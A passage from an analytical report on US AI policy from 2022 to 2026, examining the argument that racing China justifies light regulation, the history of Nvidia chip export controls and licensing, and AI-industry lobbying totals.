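4. The harm from losing that time would outweigh the risk that the rule reduces.

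Someone can believe that AI leadership is decisive and that China is close, and still support a rule that delays developers by a week. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, similarly separates the case for deregulation into parts. He rejects its assumptions that a lead in AI would last, that regulation seriously harms innovation, and that deregulation improves security overall.

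### Would leadership be decisive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the hawkish case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He argued that once AI systems can do AI research, progress could speed up so much that a country a few months ahead would have vastly superhuman systems while its rival had roughly human-level ones. The leading country could then build weapons and defences that made existing armies, and perhaps nuclear deterrents, obsolete. He wanted the United States to win clearly enough to offer China a deal, in which it would share the benefits and promise non-interference in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

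This is a stronger argument than the usual talk of beating China, because safety is part of the reason for wanting a lead. A country can stop for six months to fix a dangerous model without losing its lead if it is two years ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in being believed, because he was founding an investment firm focused on AGI when the essays appeared.

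Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, break this view into three steps. AI that does its own research lets the leader widen its lead, the leader uses that advantage to develop new military technology, and the technology lets it disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. They add that the view also depends on the belief that the people who build a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will be able to control it. Co-author Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, but the paper's account of the hawkish position is fair and relies on direct quotations.

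Each step is open to doubt. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence. Other analysts expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it gives its developer much of an advantage. And if AGI is still decades away, a month lost now will matter little. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the combined estimate gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though Rendall and colleagues note that forecasts have shortened a great deal since then.

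Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned in 2018 about talk of an AI race, accepts in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he disputes that the United States and China are already racing toward that point, and he thinks that acting as if they were could start such a race.

### How close is China, and is it racing?

Abiri writes that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The figures come from Stanford's AI Index for 2025 and are based on scores from a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Systems with similar scores can still differ greatly on hard tasks, and the figures are too old to show how American and Chinese systems compare in late 2026.

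In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to fourteen. China was close behind but had not led at any point in that period. The index compares released models. Developers use their newest models internally first, so the gap inside the laboratories could be wider or narrower.

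Whether China is racing depends on the goal. Since publishing a national plan in 2017, the Chinese government has wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, a date Lehane cites repeatedly. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI his company's main objective. But leading in AI can mean selling more of it and using it in more factories, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem intent on a race to superintelligence. A hawk could reply that a secret programme would look the same from outside, and that China might change course quickly. That is a good reason to collect intelligence on Chinese projects, as the Plan instructs agencies to do, but a weaker reason to drop a safety rule now.

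China also regulates its own developers. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of generative AI to the Chinese public. The checks largely concern political content, and they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing R1.

### Would the rule slow American developers?

Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states by March 2025 and warned that this "patchwork" could undermine American leadership. He added that states would find it easier to enforce their laws against American companies than against Chinese ones. That is true, especially of models that anyone can download. The count is less helpful, because most state bills never become law, and many dealt with matters such as deepfakes or government use of AI, which have little effect on how fast anyone trains a frontier model.

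Abiri claims the opposite, that good rules often speed up innovation. Much of his evidence comes from environmental law, where one review of the research found that regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. The comparison does not settle much, because the fear in AI is of losing the market to a rival who gets three months ahead, and that rarely happens to a carmaker.

The Plan itself contains a better argument against the premise. It says the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is now slow adoption by large organisations, and it lists distrust and a lack of clear governance and risk standards among the causes. New America, a think tank, had similarly told the White House in its comment that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. If that is right, some rules would help the United States compete, at least in the use of AI.

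Suppose a law required 30 days of government testing before the release of each frontier model, and American developers were four to seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. They assume that a month has 30 days and that Chinese developers keep the same pace throughout.

| What the test delays | Lead of 120 days | Lead of 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every release, by 30 days | Falls to 90 days and stays there | Falls to 180 days and stays there |
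| Every release, but 20 of the 30 days overlap with the company's own tests | Falls to 110 days | Falls to 200 days |
| All work on the next model, three times a year | Gone in 16 months | Gone in 28 months |

A test that delays only a model's release shortens the United States' lead by between a seventh and a quarter. This loss occurs only once, because the developer can train the next model while officials test the last. A rule that stopped research during every test would use up the whole lead within a few years. Critics of regulation often talk as if every rule would stop research, and supporters often overlook the possibility that some would.

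The effect of a pre-release test on the American lead also depends on what kind of lead it is. If Aschenbrenner is right, the decisive advantage would come from using AI for research inside the laboratory, which a pre-release test would not delay. The test would delay the revenue that pays for later training, as well as the benefits to users. But Chinese developers who learn by studying American models after release would also have to wait.

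### Is the lost time worse than the risk?

The last premise compares two dangers. Suppose a rule raises the chance that China takes the lead by *p*, and a Chinese lead would cause extra harm *L*. Suppose the rule also lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by *r*, and that catastrophe would cause harm *C*. The race argument succeeds against the rule only if *p × L* is greater than *r × C*.

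Nobody has measured any of these. But if losing control of AI would be at least as bad as Chinese dominance, the argument works only if *p* is larger than *r*. A rule that raised the chance of a Chinese lead by one percentage point would be worth having if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than one point. A hawk would answer that *r* must include catastrophes that begin in China. If the rule hands the lead to developers who take fewer precautions, it could raise the total risk even if it makes American models safer.

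Rendall and colleagues think that racing itself creates most of the danger. They warn that the United States might lose the race, that the race might lead to war, and that humanity might lose control of the winner's AI. War could break out because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win. A government that feared falling behind might also strike early or let machines make decisions about nuclear weapons. Some scholars disagree. Rendall and colleagues cite an essay by Sarah Kreps arguing that faster AGI development could make relations between states more stable.

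Of the three risks, losing the race is the least persuasive reason not to compete, since a country that stays out may fall behind anyway. Losing control would harm the winner as much as the loser. That risk is also the hardest to assess, because no one has built a superintelligence.

Abiri adds nearer dangers, including cyberattacks, mass-produced disinformation and AI that helps small groups make biological weapons. He argues that deregulation would spread these capabilities to everyone. But he also says that AI capabilities spread between countries within months. If so, American rules alone would keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands for only a few months, a problem he does not fully answer. His argument therefore depends on either Chinese cooperation, which the two governments began to discuss formally in September 2026, or some way to slow the spread.

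### Hawks who want rules

Many hawks want to slow the spread of advanced AI, which requires rules. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They take the military stakes as seriously as Aschenbrenner does, and compare a country with sole control of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI, because they think China would notice it and would sabotage it or attack the data centres before letting the United States win. They expect the two countries to deter each other in this way, and they want governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and hostile states.

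Schmidt had spent years telling Congress to outpace China, and the Center for AI Safety's sister organisation had sponsored SB 1047. Their joint strategy shows that being hawkish on China does not require favouring light regulation.

Laboratory security is the clearest case of regulation that could help the United States stay ahead of China. Anthropic warned the White House that the theft of one frontier model could "collapse the export control regime", because a thief would not need the chips used to train it. To a hawk, a rule that makes developers protect their weights preserves the American lead, even if it slows them a little. The same reasoning supports testing whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also supports limits on chip sales, over which the hawks and Nvidia disagreed. Cole McFaul, an analyst at Georgetown University, told GZERO Media that he agreed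 American leadership was important, though the outlet added that removing all AI rules could mean missing important security measures.

The Plan includes some safety measures. CAISI and the security agencies are to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and the military research agency DARPA is to fund work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Institutions that receive federal research money must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. In *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the law firm Steptoe observed that most of the safety measures were guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations, but expected some binding rules on national security to follow. Bajraktari runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, the successor to Schmidt's commission. In *Winning the AI Race*, he welcomed the Plan as the administration's most consequential step on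 AI so far.

### Did the argument change any decisions?

There is ample evidence that people use the race argument. Vance used it in Paris, Lehane and Google used it in their comments, and the Plan is titled *Winning the Race*. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was still calling for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and in September Trump wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Abiri concludes that the argument survives because it serves companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. He shows that it suits both groups, but, as with Leach's study of the Senate hearings, it is much harder to show who persuaded whom, or whether anyone would have acted differently without the argument.

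The administration would probably have cut AI rules even without competition from China. The Plan's review of federal regulations is based partly on Executive Order 14192, a 31 January 2025 order on deregulation across the whole economy. Trump was also loosening rules for industries that faced no threat from Chinese rivals. Competition with China may still explain why AI got its own plan and so much help with energy.

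The argument has also failed at times. Newsom rejected OpenAI's claim that national security was a purely federal matter, though he vetoed the bill for other reasons. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year freeze on state AI laws warned Congress that America would otherwise lose to China, but Congress did not pass the freeze.

Britain offers the best evidence of an effect on policy. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the promise in the King's Speech that July. In February 2025, two weeks after the Paris summit, the *Guardian* reported, citing three Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to stay close to the Trump administration. By September 2026 the government had still not introduced it.

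The sources were anonymous, and ministers had other reasons to wait. They were in a bitter dispute with musicians and writers over the use of copyrighted work to train AI, and they wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. Still, people inside the governing party cited the American position as a reason at the time, and there is less evidence about the motives for most decisions that year. They described a wish to avoid a quarrel with Washington, so the race argument may have affected British policy even if ministers did not believe it.

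## 2022 to 2026: chip exports, where security hawks and Nvidia wanted opposite things

Chip exports set China hawks against Nvidia, the most valuable company in the AI industry, so export decisions are some evidence of which had more influence. Many governance organisations sided with the hawks, partly because chips are among the few inputs to frontier AI that a government can count and withhold. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of these organisations, campaigned for a 2025 bill to give American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones.

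Security hawks and businesses were never entirely on opposite sides. Anthropic wanted tighter controls, and the officials who let Nvidia sell more chips said they too were trying to beat China.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced chips and computers that contain them, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It also restricted some chipmaking equipment. The bureau later described the targets as chips "critical for military advantage".

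The 2022 rule applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data connections on its best chips and sold the altered versions in China. In July 2023, as officials prepared to close this gap, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, asked the government not to add further restrictions. Three months later, the government tightened the rule. It changed the performance limits, required notice before the export of some chips just below them, and extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' purchases anywhere in the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

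The new limits used a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400.

Nvidia lost both decisions, though it kept selling chips in China by designing versions that each rule still allowed. The officials who wrote the rules already shared the security hawks' view of chips, and there is no sign that President Biden intervened for the company.

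### The diffusion rule

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licenses worldwide for advanced chips, with exceptions for some countries and buyers, and added controls on the weights of closed AI models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it.

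Nvidia attacked the rule publicly the day it came out, while Anthropic asked the new administration to keep it and tighten parts of it. In May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and American partners and allies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. Nvidia got what it wanted, but its influence on the decision is impossible to isolate, because several governments that hoped to buy its chips wanted the same outcome and Trump was undoing much of Biden's AI policy anyway.

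### The H20, banned and allowed again

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, which stopped the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club days earlier, and news reports said that the White House had then dropped its plan to restrict the chip.

Huang met Trump again in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, was among twenty security specialists and former officials who protested in a letter.

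The July meeting plausibly caused the reversal, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a bargain with Beijing over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. Both explanations fit the dates. Trump may have wanted a concession to offer China, and Huang may have persuaded him that this one would give away little.

The Chinese government then did more than Congress to limit the sales. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security backdoors in the H20, state media called the chip unsafe, and officials barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

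### The GAIN AI Act

Hawks in Congress tried to write their policy into law. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies priority over Chinese buyers for advanced chips. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. The industry was divided, as Microsoft, which buys huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, supported the act.

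In December negotiators left the bill out of the final defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led the lobbying against it with the White House's backing. A year later Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Federal lobbying reports don't break down spending by issue, so outsiders cannot check how much Nvidia spent on this bill.

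This is good evidence of Nvidia's influence, because the Senate had already adopted the text and someone had to get it removed. It is less certain how much Nvidia's lobbyists contributed, because the White House had its own reason to oppose a law that would limit the president's options while he was bargaining with China.

### Permission to sell the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. Republic World's *Trump's Approval of Nvidia's Advanced AI Chip Sales to China* (2025) reports that he wrote that Biden had forced companies to spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials also thought that selling an older chip could slow China's effort to make its own, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell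 chips stayed unavailable to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal in January 2026. Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse licences for such chips. Now they would review applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, but the main Blackwell chips exceed them.

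Exporters also had to certify that American customers would not wait longer for chips, keep shipments of each product to China and Macau below half of those to American users, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips. Chinese buyers had to screen anyone who might use the chips remotely. The condition on American supply resembles the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had just helped to defeat, but the administration can change this condition without Congress.

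The law exempts export controls of this kind from public notice and comment, so there are no filed requests to compare with the rules. Most of what is known about the discussions comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, whose leaders oppose the sales. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) describes the committee's summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. In early 2026 Commerce sent Nvidia its proposed conditions. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies for comments, and Teter presented their position on a call with US agencies at the request of Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), a republished article and a weaker source, adds that Teter told officials drafting the terms in January that he had met Trump and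 Huang and that "He wants this to go fast".

This episode left some of the most direct evidence of access in frontier AI policy. The regulated company saw the draft conditions and passed its customers' edits to the drafters. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits, and all of this happened after Trump had decided to allow the sales.

Trade with China could also explain that decision. Weeks earlier, the administration had suspended another export control for a year, and China had suspended restrictions on rare earths in exchange, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The published terms did not cover the H200, but the exchange shows that Trump was willing to trade export controls for other things he wanted.

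Hawks in both parties objected immediately. At a House hearing in January, Pottinger said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026)). Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, had already introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. His original text would have required Commerce to tell Congress before licensing sales to China of chips at least as capable as the H20, and given Congress 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January, against the White House's wishes (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). But a president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would in practice need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted.

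### What the licensing records count

On 19 November 2026 Mast published the licensing records under a provision of the export control law. Two senior Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, had earlier used the same law to demand licensing information, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, a statement from Meeks's office. Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. By 11 May Commerce had approved 879,868, about a quarter.

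The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had reviewed the risks seriously (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)). Commerce replied that its licensing followed the January rule.

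*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped as of May. Counts from later in the year measure different things.

| Date in 2026 | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| February | H200 sales approved by Commerce | None |
| 11 May | Nvidia and AMD chips approved by Commerce | 879,868 |
| 11 May | Approved chips shipped | None |
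| 14 July | H200s exported, according to Kessler | "Very few" |
| August | H200s delivered to ByteDance and Tencent on the mainland | About 10,000 each |
| August to October | Nvidia's sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation | $2.4 billion |
| November | H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |

Beijing caused much of the gap between approvals and deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China* reports that after Trump's announcement, Chinese officials told companies to pause their purchases, then limited them to "special circumstances" such as university research. Later the Chinese planning agency approved each purchase separately and made companies keep most of their US chip allowance outside the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but did not explain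 why.

The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) takes from Reuters, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At the roughly $27,000 a chip Reuters reported earlier, they would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia may not have booked all those sales, or the count may be wrong. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip in a warehouse there can count as exported even though no mainland developer can use it yet.

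The approvals are therefore the best measure of what the Trump administration was willing to allow, but they are a poor guide to how much China gained. Even small deliveries can matter. A developer running 10,000 H200s for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak training speed would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a third of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. If all the approved chips had arrived and performed like H200s, they could have performed nearly 90 times as many operations in the same period.

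### Do sales keep China dependent or speed it up?

Nvidia argues that if it cannot sell in China, Huawei gets a protected home market where it can expand production, improve its chips and set standards that other countries may adopt. Chinese developers who have written software for Nvidia's chips would find it expensive to switch, so continued sales keep them tied to an American supplier. The revenue also pays for American research. Kessler argued similarly in January that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

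Hawks answer that China is short of chips now, and that every advanced chip sold to it relieves the shortage. In a leaked transcript that gives this some support, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but received 16,000, and that he expects the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei chips and went back to training on Nvidia's.

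The two arguments are partly about different periods. A ban could slow Chinese developers for the next three years and still leave Nvidia with a stronger competitor in ten. But the argument for keeping China dependent on American chips assumes that Chinese companies are free to buy as many as they like. Beijing has let in enough to ease the shortage for training and kept much of the remaining demand for domestic suppliers, so Chinese developers benefit without becoming very dependent. It also discouraged purchases when Washington allowed them, which suggests that it would be pursuing independence whatever the Americans did.

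The hawks' case also has a weakness, because smuggling and rented chips reduced the effect of the controls, and a stricter rule achieves little if the agency responsible can't enforce it. On the evidence up to late 2026, the hawks still have the better case for the next few years. Nvidia's long-term argument could yet prove right, but it depends on China giving up a policy it shows no sign of abandoning.

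### Megaspeed and rented chips

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them. The 2023 controls covered chips "for" companies based in China but left unclear whether that included computing power delivered over the internet. The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule without a replacement ready. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries grew quickly to serve Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

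One large buyer in the region was Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. American officials began investigating it in 2024 for allegedly smuggling Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, write that Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department took it over in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. According to the House committee's summary, Kessler had given Teter permission to speak to the investigators, who told him that sharing information about an open case would be "highly unusual".

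Few companies that supply the target of an investigation get that kind of introduction. But the introduction does not prove that Nvidia stalled the case, because a transfer to federal prosecutors can also mean that a case has become more serious.

Megaspeed became a national story in late October 2026, when the Times reported Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies that she did. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to do so.

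On 16 November, Commerce released a rule on remote access to chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equal to about 750 H200s. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and Commerce contends that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, calls the rule the administration's most significant expansion of these controls so far.

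The scandal may have hurried the rule along, but it probably did not cause it. The 132-page rule appeared 18 days after the first report, and lawyers had been waiting for something like it. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security had already reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies abroad needed licences, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. The rule's authorship is more revealing. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce had approved the H200 licences, and some officials elsewhere in the administration accused it of lax enforcement, as Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers vow to subpoena Lutnick if he backs out of testimony* reports. On 23 November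 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its export blacklist.

### The hearings and the defence bill

Huang testified to House members in private on 1 December and to the Senate Banking Committee in public two days later. He conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December.

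Congress had been working on new restrictions well before the scandal. Mast filed a chip export amendment to the defence bill in June. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee included the AI OVERWATCH Act in a package of amendments to its version of the bill, according to Forkast. But the House passed its version on 22 July without comparable provisions, and the Senate bill stalled over other matters.

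In November the Republican leaders of both chambers spoke favourably of new limits. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last key lawmaker to agree to include three bills in the final package. Eastland's account, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks, describes the bills as follows.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.
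- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent overseas.
- The MATCH Act would further restrict China's access to chip-making equipment, after a period of negotiation with allies. Manufacturers such as the Dutch company ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, a softer rule than the ban in an earlier version.

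By 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland notes that the White House often seeks changes at this stage. It was also not yet public whether Congress would keep its 30-day review of individual licences. Without that review, a ban that starts at Blackwell would leave the H200 decision in place and write into law a limit Trump already says he supports.

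Nvidia also changed its position on tracking chips. It and other companies in an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but in the week of the hearings Nvidia announced that cloud companies abroad would have to use its software, which can locate chips for government audits. The technology may have improved in the meantime, but legislators still have reason to compare a company's claim that a rule is impossible with what the company manages once the rule looks likely.

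### The president's ear and the votes in Congress

Nvidia did badly while hawks in the Biden administration wrote the controls, and much better once Trump made the decisions himself. In 2025 it won on the diffusion rule, the H20, the GAIN AI Act and the H200. Several of those wins came around the time of Huang's meetings with Trump. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Meeks has also pointed to a reported $25 million donation from Nvidia for the White House ballroom, which he says came months before Trump allowed the H200 sales. The donation's timing can't prove that Nvidia got anything in return, and Trump's bargaining with China is another serious explanation for the H20 and H200 decisions.

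Huang's access to Trump did not prevent the H20 ban in April 2025, and it never got Nvidia permission to sell Blackwell chips to China. In November 2026 Trump was willing to lobby Nvidia's board on Huang's behalf, but that same month Commerce released the remote-access rule, which Trump's Treasury and National Security Council had written.

The hawks had large majorities on the relevant committee but could not turn them into law. Commerce approved nearly 880,000 chips by May 2026 despite the 42 to 2 vote in January. Republican leaders moved only after Huang had become a liability and Democrats had won control of both chambers from the following January, which gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms while their party could still write them.

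Personal access to the president therefore probably mattered more than congressional hawkishness to what the government allowed in 2025 and early 2026, mainly because the law let him decide without Congress. That access is harder to use against an ordinary safety bill, which needs votes. Its value also depends on who is president, and a later one could reverse the H200 policy as quickly as Trump adopted it.

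## 2023 to 2026: the resources of companies and of governance organisations, and the pressure on critics

Senator Jim Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act. He was probably quoting the company's total lobbying spending for 2025, which covers every issue Nvidia lobbied on. Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, puts that total at $4.95 million in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Campaigners and legislators often cite lobbying totals as evidence that companies decide AI policy, and often infer more from them than the filings support.

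### How many lobbyists work on AI

Public Citizen searched the lobbying disclosures filed with the House of Representatives from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles. It found that 3,570 lobbyists reported working on these subjects at least once in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022.

Public Citizen's other headline figure, growth of 265 percent in three years, is for the number of pairings between a lobbyist and a client, which rose from 1,672 to 6,110. A lobbyist with five clients counts five times. The number of lobbyists grew by 168 percent, from 1,332. Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, mistook the pairings for lobbyists. The pairings grew faster because the average AI lobbyist had 1.7 clients interested in AI in 2025, up from 1.3 in 2022.

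Many of these clients have little to do with frontier AI. Intuit, which makes tax software, hired 51 of the lobbyists, more than Amazon or Google. Netflix, Walmart and the American Hospital Association were also among the 30 largest clients. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year of work on hospital funding counts as much as one who worked only on AI. But the search missed filings that used a vaguer phrase, such as "energy infrastructure" for data centres.

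Companies and their trade associations accounted for 82 percent of the pairings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest. But corporate clients wanted different things. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 and argued against weaker copyright protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. A society of composers and music publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic or Apple did.

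Public Citizen's data can't support its claim that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Congress rarely changes policy on anything. Companies also hire lobbyists because legislators have started writing bills, so more bills would bring more lobbyists even if the lobbyists achieved nothing. By October 2026 members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI.

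### What the company totals include

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article in The Batch. It was still the largest spender among the big technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

Totals for the whole industry vary because they cover different companies. Issue One's figure of $71 million for 2025 covers Alphabet, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Snap and X. It leaves out Apple, Anthropic and Amazon, and Amazon alone spent $17.89 million. Moore gives more than $105 million for 11 companies that he does not name, and Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) has a slightly higher total. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech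 spends more than $226,000 per day* and *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cover 2026.

| Who counted | What the figure covers | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue One | Eight technology companies | 2025 | $71 million |
| Moore | 11 unnamed "Big Tech" companies | 2025 | More than $105 million |
| Bloomberg Government | Large technology companies | 2025 | $109 million |
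| Bloomberg Government | Fees paid to lobbying firms by clients in any industry, where the filing mentions AI or a related term | 2025 | Almost $130 million |
| Issue One | 11 technology companies and their leading trade associations | January to June 2026 | $41.8 million |
| POGO | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | July to September 2026 | About $7.5 million |

Even totals for a single company can differ. Issue One reports that Alphabet spent $16.62 million in 2025, while The Batch, using Bloomberg's figures, gives $13.10 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) points out that the three companies' own filings for the third quarter of 2026 add up to $5.79 million, not POGO's $7.5 million.

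Infobae attributes the discrepancy to accounting methods. Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from the tax code, which can include work on state laws and appeals to the public, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the narrower definition in the lobbying law. That makes the companies hard to compare, but it cannot explain why there are two different totals for the same three filings. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported, which a company's own filing should already include.

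The figures for growth in spending are more reliable than the totals, as long as the counting method stays the same. POGO found that the three companies spent 61 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that wants AI regulation, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, because Anthropic, which supports regulation, reported spending $2.11 million that quarter, almost as much as Nvidia and more than OpenAI. POGO also notes that the companies' positions vary.

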